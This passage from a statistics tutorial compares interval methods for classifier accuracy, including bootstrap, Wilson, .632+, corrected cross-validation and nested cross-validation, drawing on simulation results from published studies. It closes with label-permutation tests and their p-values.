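Perfect scores explain these failures more directly than class imbalance, the cause André and colleagues give. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 cases right in 36% of samples. The bootstrap interval is then a single point at 100% and misses the true value, so coverage cannot exceed 64%. True accuracies of 97.7% and 98.3%, which both round to 98%, would limit coverage to 69% and 58%. The calculation does not involve the class proportions, so a model with 98% accuracy on balanced classes would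 have the same problem. Imbalance matters indirectly, because a model can reach 98% on imbalanced data by always predicting the larger class.

Bowyer and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the bootstrap by simulating language-model benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly distributed between 0% and 100%, and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy at each size. The bootstrap and Wald intervals both had coverage well below the stated level on small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Both intervals were also wider than other intervals with the same actual coverage.

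The choice of accuracies partly explains this poor result. When true accuracies are evenly distributed, every possible score is equally likely. With 10 questions there are 11 possible scores, and two of them, all right and all wrong, produce zero-width intervals. So about 18% of the intervals were certain to miss the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the share is only 2%.

Wilson's interval did well in the same simulations, as did a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all accuracies as equally plausible. That prior matched how Bowyer and colleagues generated the data, which gave the Bayesian method an advantage, so they repeated the experiment with accuracies concentrated near particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then sometimes too wide on small samples, but their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the Wald intervals.

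*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for evaluating language models, reports similar problems. The table shows average coverage on simulated right-or-wrong answers.

| Number of cases | Percentile | BCa | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 67.8% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 87.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 92.9% | 94.6% |

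The lowest coverage in any setting was about 17% for the percentile bootstrap and 91% for Wilson's interval. The bootstrap's coverage can fall this low when accuracy is very high. With 15 cases and a true accuracy of 99%, for instance, 86% of test sets would have perfect scores, and resampling them would give intervals that contain only 100%. On data from real evaluations, the percentile bootstrap did better, with 85.5% coverage at 15 cases and 95.3% at 100.

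These studies disagree about how many cases the bootstrap needs, largely because they cover different levels of accuracy. For a classifier that is right about 65% of the time, the choice of interval method makes little difference at 40 cases. When accuracy is near 100%, the bootstrap interval can be badly wrong even with 100 cases. Wilson's interval is reliable in both situations and takes one line of arithmetic, so there is little reason to bootstrap plain accuracy.

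### Where the bootstrap is useful

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for testing language models, uses Wilson's interval for accuracy and the percentile and BCa bootstraps for other metrics. This division is sensible because many metrics are not simple proportions of right answers.

The bootstrap can also give an interval for balanced accuracy. The earlier classifier got 21 of 30 cases right in the larger class and 8 of 10 in the smaller, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The analyst can draw 30 cases with replacement from the larger class and 10 from the smaller, average the two classes' accuracies, and repeat. The percentile interval runs from about 58% to 88%. About 70% of the variance comes from the 10 cases in the smaller class, so adding more cases from the larger class would hardly narrow the interval. If the class sizes in the original test set were random, drawing from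 all 40 cases together and letting the class sizes vary would better match how the set was sampled.

André and colleagues found that the percentile bootstrap interval for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with roughly 50 cases, but the interval for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. In the skin-lesion data set, coverage for one model's balanced accuracy was only 8% with 50 cases. The smaller class made up 2% of the images, so a sample of 50 would contain about one such image on average and often none. That is too few for any resampling method to estimate how well a classifier recognises the class.

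The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision for a class of interest. Precision is the share of the cases assigned to the class that really belong there. The formula simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number missed. In the running example, with A as the class of interest, the classifier finds 13 cases, misses 7 and raises 7 false alarms. Its F1 is 26/40, or 65%, the same as its accuracy.

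The two scores are not equally certain, however. Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for F1,

√(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)),

which gives 8.8 percentage points in this example, compared with 7.5 for accuracy. F1 ignores the 13 cases of class B that the classifier labelled correctly, so it uses less of the data. An analyst who applied Wilson's formula to 26/40 would get an interval that is too narrow for F1. The bootstrap avoids this mistake without any derivation, because it recalculates F1 on every sample.

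Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 have coverage below the stated level in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian alternative that adds one to each of the four cells of the table of labels and predictions. It then draws 2,000 random sets of cell proportions that are plausible given those counts, calculates F1 for each set and uses the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Anglin similarly adds imaginary cases to all four cells, then bootstraps as usual. Both methods avoid treating an empty cell as proof that a kind of error never happens.

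A third metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), applies to classifiers that give each case a score instead of only a label. It is the probability that a random case from the class of interest scores higher than a random case from the other class. With 20 cases in each class, there are 400 pairs, but each case appears in 20 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A binomial formula with *n* = 400 would greatly exaggerate the precision. Berrar cites AUC as a metric whose sampling distribution can be very hard to derive. The bootstrap draws cases rather than pairs and keeps each score with its label, so the bootstrap samples preserve the dependence between pairs.

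André and colleagues found that BCa had better coverage than the percentile method for AUC and F1 in small samples, but they consider the percentile method the most robust across the settings they studied. They also warn against accepting a program's default method without thought. SciPy's bootstrap function, for example, uses BCa by default.

The bootstrap is also convenient for comparing two classifiers on the same test set. Suppose a second classifier gets 31 of the 40 cases right and the first gets 26. On 7 cases only the second is right, and on 2 only the first is. The difference in accuracy is 12.5 percentage points. For each bootstrap sample, the analyst draws 40 cases with replacement, calculates both accuracies on them and subtracts. Cases on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong add nothing to the difference. The standard error of the difference is 7.2 points. Resampling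 separately for each classifier would give 10.0 points, because it ignores that both classifiers tend to be right or wrong on the same cases.

Joint resampling can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Comparing classifiers via bootstrapped confidence intervals* considers two classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 78% on 1,000 cases. The interval for the difference includes zero when the two sets of results are resampled separately, but excludes it whenever they are resampled jointly and their correlation is above 0.5. Correlations that high are common when one classifier is a modified version of the other. Among four closely related classifiers trained on measurements of iris flowers, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

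Pairing does not solve the small-sample problem. In simulations of paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried, including the bootstrap, had coverage far below the stated level when there were few questions. As an extreme example, if two classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same 40 cases, every bootstrap difference is zero, so the interval again has no width.

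## Intervals for a procedure that is retrained

Bootstrapping a test set gives an interval for one trained classifier. The maker of the junk filter needs more than that, because the filter's rules change with every user's mail. A researcher with only 40 cases can't spare any for a separate test set. Both need to retrain the learning procedure on resampled data. This estimates accuracy well, but turning the estimate into an interval is much harder, and several popular ways of doing it are wrong.

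### Out-of-bag cases

Suppose the researcher draws a bootstrap sample of 40 from the 40 available cases, trains a classifier on it and tests the classifier on the out-of-bag cases, which are those never drawn.

A single draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 as n grows.

For n = 40, the probability that a bootstrap sample omits a given case is 0.363. On average, the sample therefore contains 25 or 26 distinct cases and leaves 14 or 15 for testing.

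So few test cases give a rough estimate, and the researcher repeats the process many times. For each case, they take only the classifiers whose training sample lacked it and work out how often those classifiers got it wrong. The average over all cases is the out-of-bag error (papers on these methods usually work with the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy):

err_oob = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ_b L(yᵢ, f_b(xᵢ)).

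Here Sᵢ is the set of bootstrap samples without case i, the inner sum runs over those samples, f_b is the classifier trained on sample b, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, compared this estimate with leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all cases but one and tests on that one. In all 24 of their simulation experiments, with training sets of 14 to 100 cases, the out-of-bag error varied less from one training set to the next. Its standard deviation was typically 21% smaller, about the same effect as increasing the training set by 60%. The improvement comes from averaging, because a small change in the data can flip a single classifier's answer but only slightly changes the average answer of many classifiers.

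The drawback is that the out-of-bag error tends to be biased upward, because a classifier trained on 25 distinct cases usually makes more errors than one trained on 40. Efron and Tibshirani cite earlier calculations by Efron, which show that the out-of-bag error behaves much like the error from training on half the data and testing on the other half.

### The .632 and .632+ estimators

The error on the training cases themselves is too low, and the out-of-bag error is too high. Efron proposed a compromise in 1983:

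err_.632 = 0.368 × err_train + 0.632 × err_oob.

The weights come from a rough argument about distance. Classifiers tend to make more errors on cases unlike those they trained on. A training case is at distance zero from the training set, while a new case is on average 1/n, in suitable units, from the nearest of n training cases. An out-of-bag case is about 1/(0.632n) away, because the bootstrap sample has only 0.632n distinct cases. If the error rate rises linearly with distance, the true error lies 63.2% of the way from the training error to the out-of-bag error.

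The argument breaks down for procedures that memorise their training data. One-nearest-neighbour gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Suppose that the labels are coin tosses, unrelated to the features. Every training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is 0. On out-of-bag cases the classifier is guessing, and the error is 0.5. The .632 estimator gives

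0.368 × 0 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316,

which is an apparent accuracy of 68% on pure noise. Breiman, Friedman and colleagues pointed out this example in 1984.

Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ estimator shifts weight to the out-of-bag error when the procedure overfits. To judge how much overfitting there is, they needed to know how bad the error would be if features and labels were unrelated. They estimate this no-information error rate by pairing every label with every prediction, including predictions made for other cases, and counting the mismatches:

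err_none = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(yᵢ, f(xⱼ)).

With 40 cases there are 1,600 pairs. For two classes the sum simplifies to p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of labels in one class and q is the share of predictions in that class. If the classes are equally common, the sum is 0.5 whatever the classifier predicts. For the earlier classifier that got 21 of 30 and 8 of 10 right, it is 0.46. This is the error rate of a rule that ignores the features but predicts each class as often as that classifier does, and it corresponds to 54% accuracy.

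The relative overfitting rate R and the weight w are then

R = (err_oob − err_train) / (err_none − err_train),

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

and the estimate is

err_.632+ = (1 − w) × err_train + w × err_oob.

With no overfitting, R is 0 and the weight w is the usual 0.632. For one-nearest-neighbour on random labels, R = (0.5 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 1, so w = 1 and the estimate is 0.5, which is correct. Most procedures fall in between. If a procedure trained on 40 balanced cases has a training error of 10% and an out-of-bag error of 38%, R is 0.7 and w is 0.85. The .632 estimate of its accuracy is 72%, and the .632+ estimate is 66%.

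The result of 0.5 assumes that the out-of-bag error is exactly 0.5. In Efron and Tibshirani's simulations of one-nearest-neighbour on random labels, the .632+ error averaged 0.413 with 14 training cases and 0.439 with 20. These averages are too low because Efron and Tibshirani cap the out-of-bag error at the no-information rate. An out-of-bag error of 0.6 therefore becomes 0.5, while one of 0.4 becomes 0.36, because R is then below 1 and the training error of zero gets some weight. The .632+ estimates were still typically closer to the truth than leave-one-out cross-validation, with root-mean-square errors of 0.128 and 0.092 compared with 0.168 and 0.136. Over all 24 experiments, the median ratio of the .632+ root-mean-square error to that of cross-validation was 0.78. Efron and Tibshirani acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the cap.

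### From an estimate to an interval

Even a good estimate of accuracy can be far from the truth on a particular data set, so it needs an interval that reflects the likely size of the error. In Efron and Tibshirani's simulations, the random choice of training data contributed about 10 percentage points to the standard deviation of the out-of-bag error, and the random choice of 50 bootstrap samples contributed about 2. Drawing 50,000 bootstrap samples would nearly eliminate the variation from bootstrap sampling, but it would not reduce the variation from the training data.

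Efron and Tibshirani estimate the larger component from how much the out-of-bag error would change if one case counted slightly more. Each case affects the result both as a test case and as a training case for the classifiers that label the others. The obvious formula, which treats the 40 per-case error rates as independent, accounts only for a case's role in testing, and its standard error is usually too small. On one simulated data set of 20 cases, their method gave a standard error of 10.0 points with 1,000 bootstrap samples and 18.7 points with only the first 50. The actual standard deviation was 11.0 points. The standard error can therefore need more bootstrap samples than the error estimate itself.

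A popular recipe skips this step. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Calculate Bootstrap Confidence Intervals For Machine Learning Results in Python* draws 1,000 bootstrap samples, each half the size of the data set, from medical records used to predict diabetes. It trains a decision tree on each sample, scores the tree on the rows left out, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 1,000 scores. The tutorial presents the resulting range, 64.4% to 73.0%, as a 95% confidence interval for the model's true skill.

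This looks like the percentile interval for a test set, but the scores measure something else. Let D be the data set and S the score from one random split of it. The total variance of S has two parts:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | D]) + E[Var(S | D)].

The term Var(E[S | D]) describes how much the average score would change if the researcher collected a new data set, which is the uncertainty a confidence interval around the average needs to capture. The term E[Var(S | D)] describes how much scores differ between splits of the same data. All 1,000 scores in the tutorial come from one data set, so their spread estimates only the variation between splits, which averaging over many splits removes.

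The interval can look plausible if the two parts happen to be similar in size, but the analyst can change one without changing the other. The interval therefore depends on the size of the bootstrap samples, as one reader of the tutorial noticed. It is also centred in the wrong place, because a half-size bootstrap sample contains only about 300 distinct rows of the 768 in the data set, so the scores come from trees trained on much less data than the researcher has.

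Bootstrapping a single held-out set without retraining is valid for a trained classifier, although the tutorial's author doubted this when another reader asked about it.

### Copies in the training and test parts

The analyst could also treat cross-validated accuracy as the statistic and bootstrap it. This means drawing a bootstrap sample of 40, running ten-fold cross-validation on it, recording the accuracy, and repeating. The percentiles of these accuracies would reflect the effect of changing the data, which the tutorial's recipe leaves out.

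Cross-validating a bootstrap sample is a problem because the sample contains copies of cases, and one copy can land in the test part while another lands in the training part. Each fold trains on 36 of the 40 draws. The probability that none of those 36 is a copy of a given test case is (39/40)³⁶ = 0.40, so about 60% of the test cases have a copy in the training part.

On random labels, one-nearest-neighbour correctly classifies the 60% of cases that have copies in the training data, because each case's nearest neighbour is its own copy. It also gets about half of the other 40% right, so its accuracy is about 80%, or 32 out of 40, although there is nothing to learn. Procedures that memorise less will gain less from the copies, but the analyst has no easy way to tell how much they gain.

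Jiang, Varma and Simon (2008), in *Calculating Confidence Intervals for Prediction Error in Microarray Classification Using Resampling*, solved this problem by keeping copies of a case together. Their bootstrap case cross-validation draws a bootstrap sample and then, for each distinct case in it, removes all copies of that case, trains on the rest and tests on the removed case. Each result counts as many times as the case appears in the sample. This gives one error rate per bootstrap sample, and the interval comes from the percentiles of these rates.

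Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and a typical study has 5,000 to 50,000 variables but only 20 to 300 patients (Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues, *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, 2008). In such small samples the loss of distinct training cases matters, and Jiang and colleagues found that their plain percentile interval was too conservative. They correct it by moving the interval down by the average error over the bootstrap samples minus the ordinary leave-one-out error. The corrected interval was mildly conservative in every setting they studied, and it did better than the alternatives in small to moderate samples. The BCa interval had coverage substantially below the stated level, even though its adjustments are meant to improve on plain percentiles. Two methods that split the sample once into training and test parts gave intervals that were too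 wide.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 bootstrap samples of 100 cases, the method needs about 6,400 training runs. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues benchmarked it against other interval methods and found that its coverage on data sets of 100 cases was generally acceptable but no better than that of faster methods. With a random forest, it took about 19 minutes per interval, while one of the methods they recommend took four seconds.

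Test cases can influence training through feature selection as well as through copies. In microarray studies, researchers often select a few promising genes before fitting a classifier. Boulesteix and colleagues stress that this selection is part of building the classifier. If a researcher selects genes using all the patients before starting cross-validation, the test patients have helped to choose the features, and the estimated accuracy is too high. No interval formula corrects for this, so the researcher has to repeat the selection inside every training set.

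### Why folds are not independent

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't duplicate cases, but its results still depend on one another. With 40 cases in ten folds, each classifier trains on 36 cases, and any two classifiers share 32 of them. An unusual case that distorts one classifier will probably distort most of the others. Each case also serves as a test case once and as a training case nine times.

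The naive method ignores all this. It takes the ten fold accuracies, calculates their variance s², and uses s²/10 as the squared standard error of the mean. Suppose instead that each fold accuracy has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. With K folds, the variance of their mean is

σ² × (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K).

If ρ is positive, this is larger than σ²/K. But s² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because variation shared by all the folds doesn't show up in the differences between them. The naive standard error is therefore too small, both because it omits the covariance and because it underestimates the variance of each fold.

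Even weak dependence between errors can increase the standard error substantially. For 26 correct out of 40, the binomial standard error is 7.5 percentage points. If the errors on every pair of cases had a correlation of 0.02, the standard error would be 10.1 points, because the small contributions of all 780 pairs add up.

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits makes the naive method worse. An analyst who averages accuracy over 1,000 splits and divides the standard deviation by √1000 gets a tiny standard error, though the study still has only 40 cases. Varoquaux (2018), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned brain-imaging researchers about this. He put realistic error bars at around ±10 percentage points for 100 samples and found that the standard error across folds strongly underestimates them. Even 100 fully independent test cases give a binomial margin of ±9.8 points at 50%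 accuracy.

### No unbiased estimate of the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2003 that estimating the covariance from the data and adding it in cannot work in general. As Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues summarise the result, no universal unbiased estimator exists for the variance of K-fold cross-validation.

The running example shows why. Let μ be the expected error and v the variance of the error on one case. Let c be the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold, and d the covariance for two cases in different folds. Each case shares its fold with 3 others and has 36 cases in other folds, so the variance of the cross-validated error is

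V = (v + 3c + 36d)/40.

One run of cross-validation gives 40 errors, and we have to estimate their variances and covariances from products of those errors. The square of one error has expected value v + μ². The product of two errors has expected value c + μ² if they are from the same fold and d + μ² if they are from different folds. Weighting these three by 1/40, 3/40 and 36/40 gives V + μ². The μ² remains because the weights needed to produce V add up to one, and it would cancel only if they added up to zero. The data also provide no separate estimate of μ² to subtract, since the expected square of the average error includes the same covariances.

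If all ten folds score badly, the analyst can't tell whether the procedure is bad or the data set happened to be unrepresentative in a way that affected every fold. The analyst would need a second data set to tell these apart.

The result rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every population, but a slightly biased or conservative estimator can still be useful. Every practical method either uses one of these or changes the quantity that the interval is meant to cover.

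### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio proposed the simplest repair, also in 2003. It applies to repeated random splits of the data into n₁ training cases and n₂ test cases. If s² is the variance of the scores from K splits, the squared standard error is

SE² = (1/K + n₂/n₁) × s².

The naive formula includes only the 1/K term. For ten splits with 90% of the data in training, the corrected factor is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error 45% larger.

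The extra term follows from the variance formula for correlated folds. Dividing the true variance of the mean by the average value of s² gives 1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ). The correlation ρ is unknown, and Nadeau and Bengio in effect set it equal to the share of cases used for testing. This makes ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to n₂/n₁, which is 1/9 when the share is 10%. The value of ρ is a guess and may not suit a given procedure, but the correction sensibly prevents an analyst from obtaining a narrow interval just by running more splits, because n₂/n₁ remains as 1/K approaches zero. With 1,000 splits and a 10% share, the corrected standard error is more than ten times the naive one.

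Analysts also apply the correction to ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. Suppose the ten folds in the running example have 3, 2, 4, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 2 correct answers out of 4. The total is 26, and the variance of the fold accuracies is 0.058. The naive standard error is 7.6 percentage points and the corrected one is 11.1. Both intervals use the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The naive interval runs from 48% to 82% and the corrected one from 40% to 90%.

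The correction also gives a rough estimate of the error in the tutorial's percentiles. With 1,000 splits, the standard error is about √(n₂/n₁) times the standard deviation of the scores. The tutorial's samples leave out about 466 rows and contain about 302 distinct ones, so this factor is 1.24 and the interval is about a fifth too narrow. With 90/10 splits, the factor would have been one third and the interval three times as wide as it should be. Nadeau and Bengio did not design their rule for bootstrap samples, so these figures are approximate, but the error can clearly go in either direction.

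### An interval for the ten classifiers

In 2020, Bayle and colleagues proposed an interval for a different target, the average true accuracy of the classifiers trained during cross-validation (ten in the running example). They proved that, for sufficiently stable procedures, the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the data set grows.

One version of the standard error treats all n right-or-wrong results as a single sample, so for accuracy it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 26 correct out of 40, this gives a 95% interval of 50.2% to 79.8%. This is the Wald interval, and it has the Wald interval's faults, such as zero width when all n results are correct.

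The naive standard error is correct when the target is the average true accuracy of the ten classifiers. An unlucky data set makes all ten worse, which lowers both the cross-validated accuracy and the target, so most of the shared variation cancels. If the target is instead the average accuracy of the procedure over all possible training sets, it does not change with the data set. The shared variation then counts as error, and the naive standard error is wrong.

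The interval is useful if the ten classifiers themselves are of interest, but researchers normally discard them and use one trained on all the data. For a stable procedure, the final classifier's error differs little from theirs. In the benchmark, the interval covered its own target well at all sample sizes. For procedures that kept improving with more data, however, its coverage of the final classifier's error fell as the data sets grew, because the interval became narrow enough for the difference between training on 90% and 100% of the data to matter. Coverage was worst for decision trees, and it fell further as the number of folds rose. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suggest that their untuned trees reacted too strongly to single training cases for the theory to apply.

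### Nested cross-validation and split halves

Bates and colleagues showed that cross-validation is a weak guide to the error of the particular model trained on the data. They also proposed an interval meant to capture that error, based on nested cross-validation, which directly measures how wrong cross-validation tends to be.

With 40 cases and five folds, the analyst sets aside 8 cases and estimates the error by four-fold cross-validation on the other 32. The analyst then trains a classifier on all 32 and tests it on the 8. The squared difference between the two error rates reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the noise from testing on only 8 cases. Subtracting an estimate of that noise leaves the inaccuracy. The analyst repeats this for each fold and for many random divisions of the data, then averages the results.

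The result is an estimated mean squared error for cross-validation on 32 cases. A factor of (K − 1)/K, here 4/5, adjusts it to 40. Because the estimate is itself noisy and can even come out negative, Bates and colleagues limit the final standard error. It can't be smaller than the naive one or larger than √K times the naive one. In the running example, those limits are about 7.5 and 16.9 percentage points. The method also shifts the centre of the interval to allow for training on fewer cases. There is no formal proof that the interval has the right coverage. (Many machine-learning papers use "nested cross-validation" for something else, an inner loop that tunes settings within each training set. That loop gives no interval.)

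Nadeau and Bengio's second proposal, Conservative-Z, avoids the dependence by splitting the data into halves and estimating the error separately on each, using repeated random splits within each half. The halves share no cases, so the two estimates are independent, and half of their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a study of half the size. Averaging over several random divisions into halves makes this estimate more stable. Smaller studies have more variable results, so the interval is usually too wide, hence the name.

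### How the methods compare

The benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the largest comparison of these methods, covers 13 interval methods and 19 prediction problems, 10 of them two-class classification problems. The main experiments took more than 135 years of processor time. For each problem, they usually drew 500 separate data sets of a given size, from 100 to 10,000 cases, and computed an interval for each. They used a further 100,000 cases to calculate the true error.

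Few real data sets are large enough for such a design, so all but one of the problems use data simulated for the study. In seven of these, the rows come from a language model fine-tuned on a real table. The main results leave out three problems that were so difficult that every method failed on them. All three involve predicting numbers rather than classes, so leaving them out doesn't inflate the results for classifiers.

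The initial screening was lenient. A method passed if its 95% intervals had an average coverage of at least 85% and were at most about twice as wide as necessary. Only five methods remained after this screening and a closer look at the results: the corrected interval for repeated splits, nested cross-validation, Conservative-Z, Bayle and colleagues' interval, and a plain interval from a single test set. No bootstrap method remained, including the out-of-bag and .632+ intervals, which used standard errors based on Efron and Tibshirani's. The .632+ estimator is a poor basis for an interval, though it may well be the best point estimate for a small data set.

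With a single split that used 90% of the cases for training and 10% for testing, average coverage was about four percentage points below the stated 95%. A single split avoids the dependence problem entirely, since each case is used only for training or only for testing. But the intervals were much wider than those from repeated splits, because only 10% of the cases were tested.

Dietterich's 5×2 cross-validation, which splits the data in half five times, did worse. With random forests, its coverage was about 90% on small data sets and fell sharply on larger ones, because it trains on only half the cases.

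The table shows the settings that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend. Fischer and Schulz-Kümpel's *mlr3inferr*, a free R package, implements them.

| Data set | Method | Settings | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 cases | Nested cross-validation | 5 folds, 25 repetitions | 625 |
| Up to 100 cases | Conservative-Z | 25 divisions into halves, 10 splits each | 510 |
| Larger | Nadeau-Bengio correction | 25 splits, 90% for training | 25 |
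| Larger | Conservative-Z | 10 divisions into halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

The correction for repeated splits is the obvious default for larger data sets because it takes little computation, is easy to program, and had coverage close to that of Conservative-Z with narrower intervals. Both methods also work in principle for metrics such as AUC and F1, whereas nested cross-validation needs a metric that is an average over single cases. The number of repetitions matters for nested cross-validation. With only three, it did noticeably worse on tuned neural networks, where the standard error almost always ended up at one of its limits.

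In the benchmark, each method's intervals had similar coverage for the accuracy of the classifier trained on the data and for the average accuracy of the procedure, although in theory the two need different intervals. Which of the two an estimate came closer to depended more on the learning procedure than on the interval method. A researcher who chooses one of the recommended methods can reasonably use its interval for either purpose, at least for procedures like those in the benchmark.

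The smallest data sets in the benchmark had 100 cases, so applying its recommendations to a study of 40 is an extrapolation. The interval for such a study will be wide whichever method is used. Even the naive interval for 26 out of 40 spans more than 30 percentage points, and the corrected one spans 50. A researcher with tens of thousands of independent cases doesn't need any of these methods and can instead set some cases aside, train once and use a Wilson interval.

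## Testing accuracy by shuffling the labels

Testing whether the features carry any information about the labels is easier than constructing a confidence interval for the accuracy of a retrained procedure. If the features carry no such information, a copy of the data with shuffled labels is as likely as the original, so the analyst can generate as many data sets under the null hypothesis as computing time allows.

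Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, recommended label shuffling to brain-imaging researchers, who typically have few scans and very many measurements per scan. They describe statistical significance as a weaker guarantee than a bound on the error rate.

### The algorithm

1. Calculate the accuracy with the true labels.
2. Put the labels in a random order. Each case keeps its features but may receive another case's label.
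3. Calculate the accuracy again, in exactly the same way as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *m* times. Let *b* be the number of shuffles with an accuracy at least as high as that of the true labels.

The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 30 of 999 shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the true labels give, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. Shuffling changes neither the features nor the class sizes, so strongly correlated features or unequal classes affect the shuffled scores and the true score in the same way.

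### Why the p-value is valid

Suppose that the null is true and the cases are independent draws from the population. The labels are then exchangeable. With 20 labels of each class, there are C(40, 20), or about 138 billion, ways to distribute them over 40 cases, and all of them are equally likely. The rest follows in five steps:

1. The true labelling is one random draw from these 138 billion.
2. Each shuffle is another random draw from the same 138 billion, independent of the true labelling and of the other shuffles.
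3. The analyst scores all m + 1 labellings in the same way, so the scores are m + 1 independent draws from one distribution.
4. If no two scores are equal, the true labelling is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to m + 1. Its rank is b + 1, because b shuffles beat it.
5. The probability that its rank is k or better is therefore k/(m + 1), which means that

P(p ≤ k/(m + 1)) = k/(m + 1).

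With 999 shuffles, a p-value of 0.05 or less means that the accuracy with the true labels ranks in the top 50 of 1,000. Under the null hypothesis, this happens 5% of the time, which is the intended false-positive rate.

Ties are common because accuracy can take only a few values. The count *b* includes shuffles that tie with the true labels. This can only raise the p-value, so the false-positive rate is at most 5%.

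The argument holds for any classifier, number of features or metric, as long as the labels are exchangeable. If several cases come from the same patient, for example, the analyst may need to restrict the shuffles to preserve the grouping.

### Why the p-value is never zero

Under the null, the true labelling is one of m + 1 equally likely labellings, and the added 1 in the numerator counts it. Golland and Fischl used the simpler formula b/m, which gives a p-value of zero when no shuffle reaches the true score. A p-value of zero would mean that this result is impossible under the null, but it happens with probability 1/(m + 1).

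The difference matters most when there are few shuffles. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21 under the null, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. With 10,000 shuffles, the two formulas agree almost exactly at the 5% level.

A p-value of zero can still cause false positives when there are many tests. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 brain locations, none of which carries any information, with 999 shuffles each. About ten locations will have *b* = 0. If they are reported as p = 0, they will survive any correction for multiple testing, because zero multiplied by 10,000 is still zero. Phipson and Smyth put the rule in the title of a 2010 paper, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

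### How many shuffles to use

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the analyst needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05. The proof holds even for so few, but the result then depends heavily on which shuffles the computer happens to draw. If p is the value that an unlimited number of shuffles would give, the standard error of the simulated p-value is about

√(p(1 − p)/m).

At p = 0.05, this is 0.022 for 100 shuffles and 0.007 for 999.

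In the running example, unlimited shuffles of the test labels would give a p-value of 0.056, as the exact calculation below shows. An analyst who used 100 shuffles would still get 0.05 or less about a third of the time. The chance falls to about 17% with 999 shuffles and about 0.3% with 9,999, so there is no reason to stop at 999 if shuffling takes little compute.

Golland and Fischl suggest stopping once further shuffles change the simulated distribution little. This is reasonable if the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the p-value is below 0.05. Adding shuffles until the p-value falls below 0.05, or trying new random seeds until it does, makes false positives more likely.

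### Fixed predictions or retraining

Step 3 of the algorithm can mean two things. In permutation with fixed predictions, the analyst trains one classifier, records its predictions on the test set and shuffles only the test labels. In permutation with retraining, the analyst shuffles all the labels, including the training labels, and repeats the whole learning procedure and evaluation for each shuffle.

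*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of shuffling labels when the data are split into a training half and a test half. "Half-permutation" keeps the classifier's predictions fixed and shuffles only the test labels, while "full-permutation" shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time. Both keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any number of features. Half-permutation requires only one training run. Full-permutation can give a less conservative threshold, because the shuffled accuracies can take more values.

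Permutation with fixed predictions tests whether one trained classifier's outputs are related to the labels. This suits the maker of the blood-cell instrument, who sells a single classifier. Permutation with retraining tests whether the learning procedure can find any relationship between the inputs and the labels in data like these, which suits the maker of the junk filter.

A significant result from either version is evidence that the features carry information about the labels, because a classifier's predictions depend only on the features. A non-significant result is harder to interpret, because the features may still be informative. With fixed predictions, this classifier may have learned nothing even though another trained on the same data would have learned something. With retraining, the training procedure may be unsuited to the pattern. For example, suppose a case belongs to class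 A when its two features have the same sign and to class B when the signs differ. The features determine the label completely, but if all four sign combinations are equally common, a procedure that can only draw a straight boundary through the origin will do no better than guessing.

Golland and Fischl define the null as the hypothesis that the chosen family of classifiers cannot reliably learn the relationship between data and labels. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, a longer paper with the same main title, also write it as the independence of data and labels. Shuffling simulates independence, so the proof covers only the null of independence. The data in the example with the two signs violate that null, even though a straight boundary cannot exploit the dependence.

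Besides label shuffling, Ojala and Garriga study a test that shuffles the features within each class, which has a different null.

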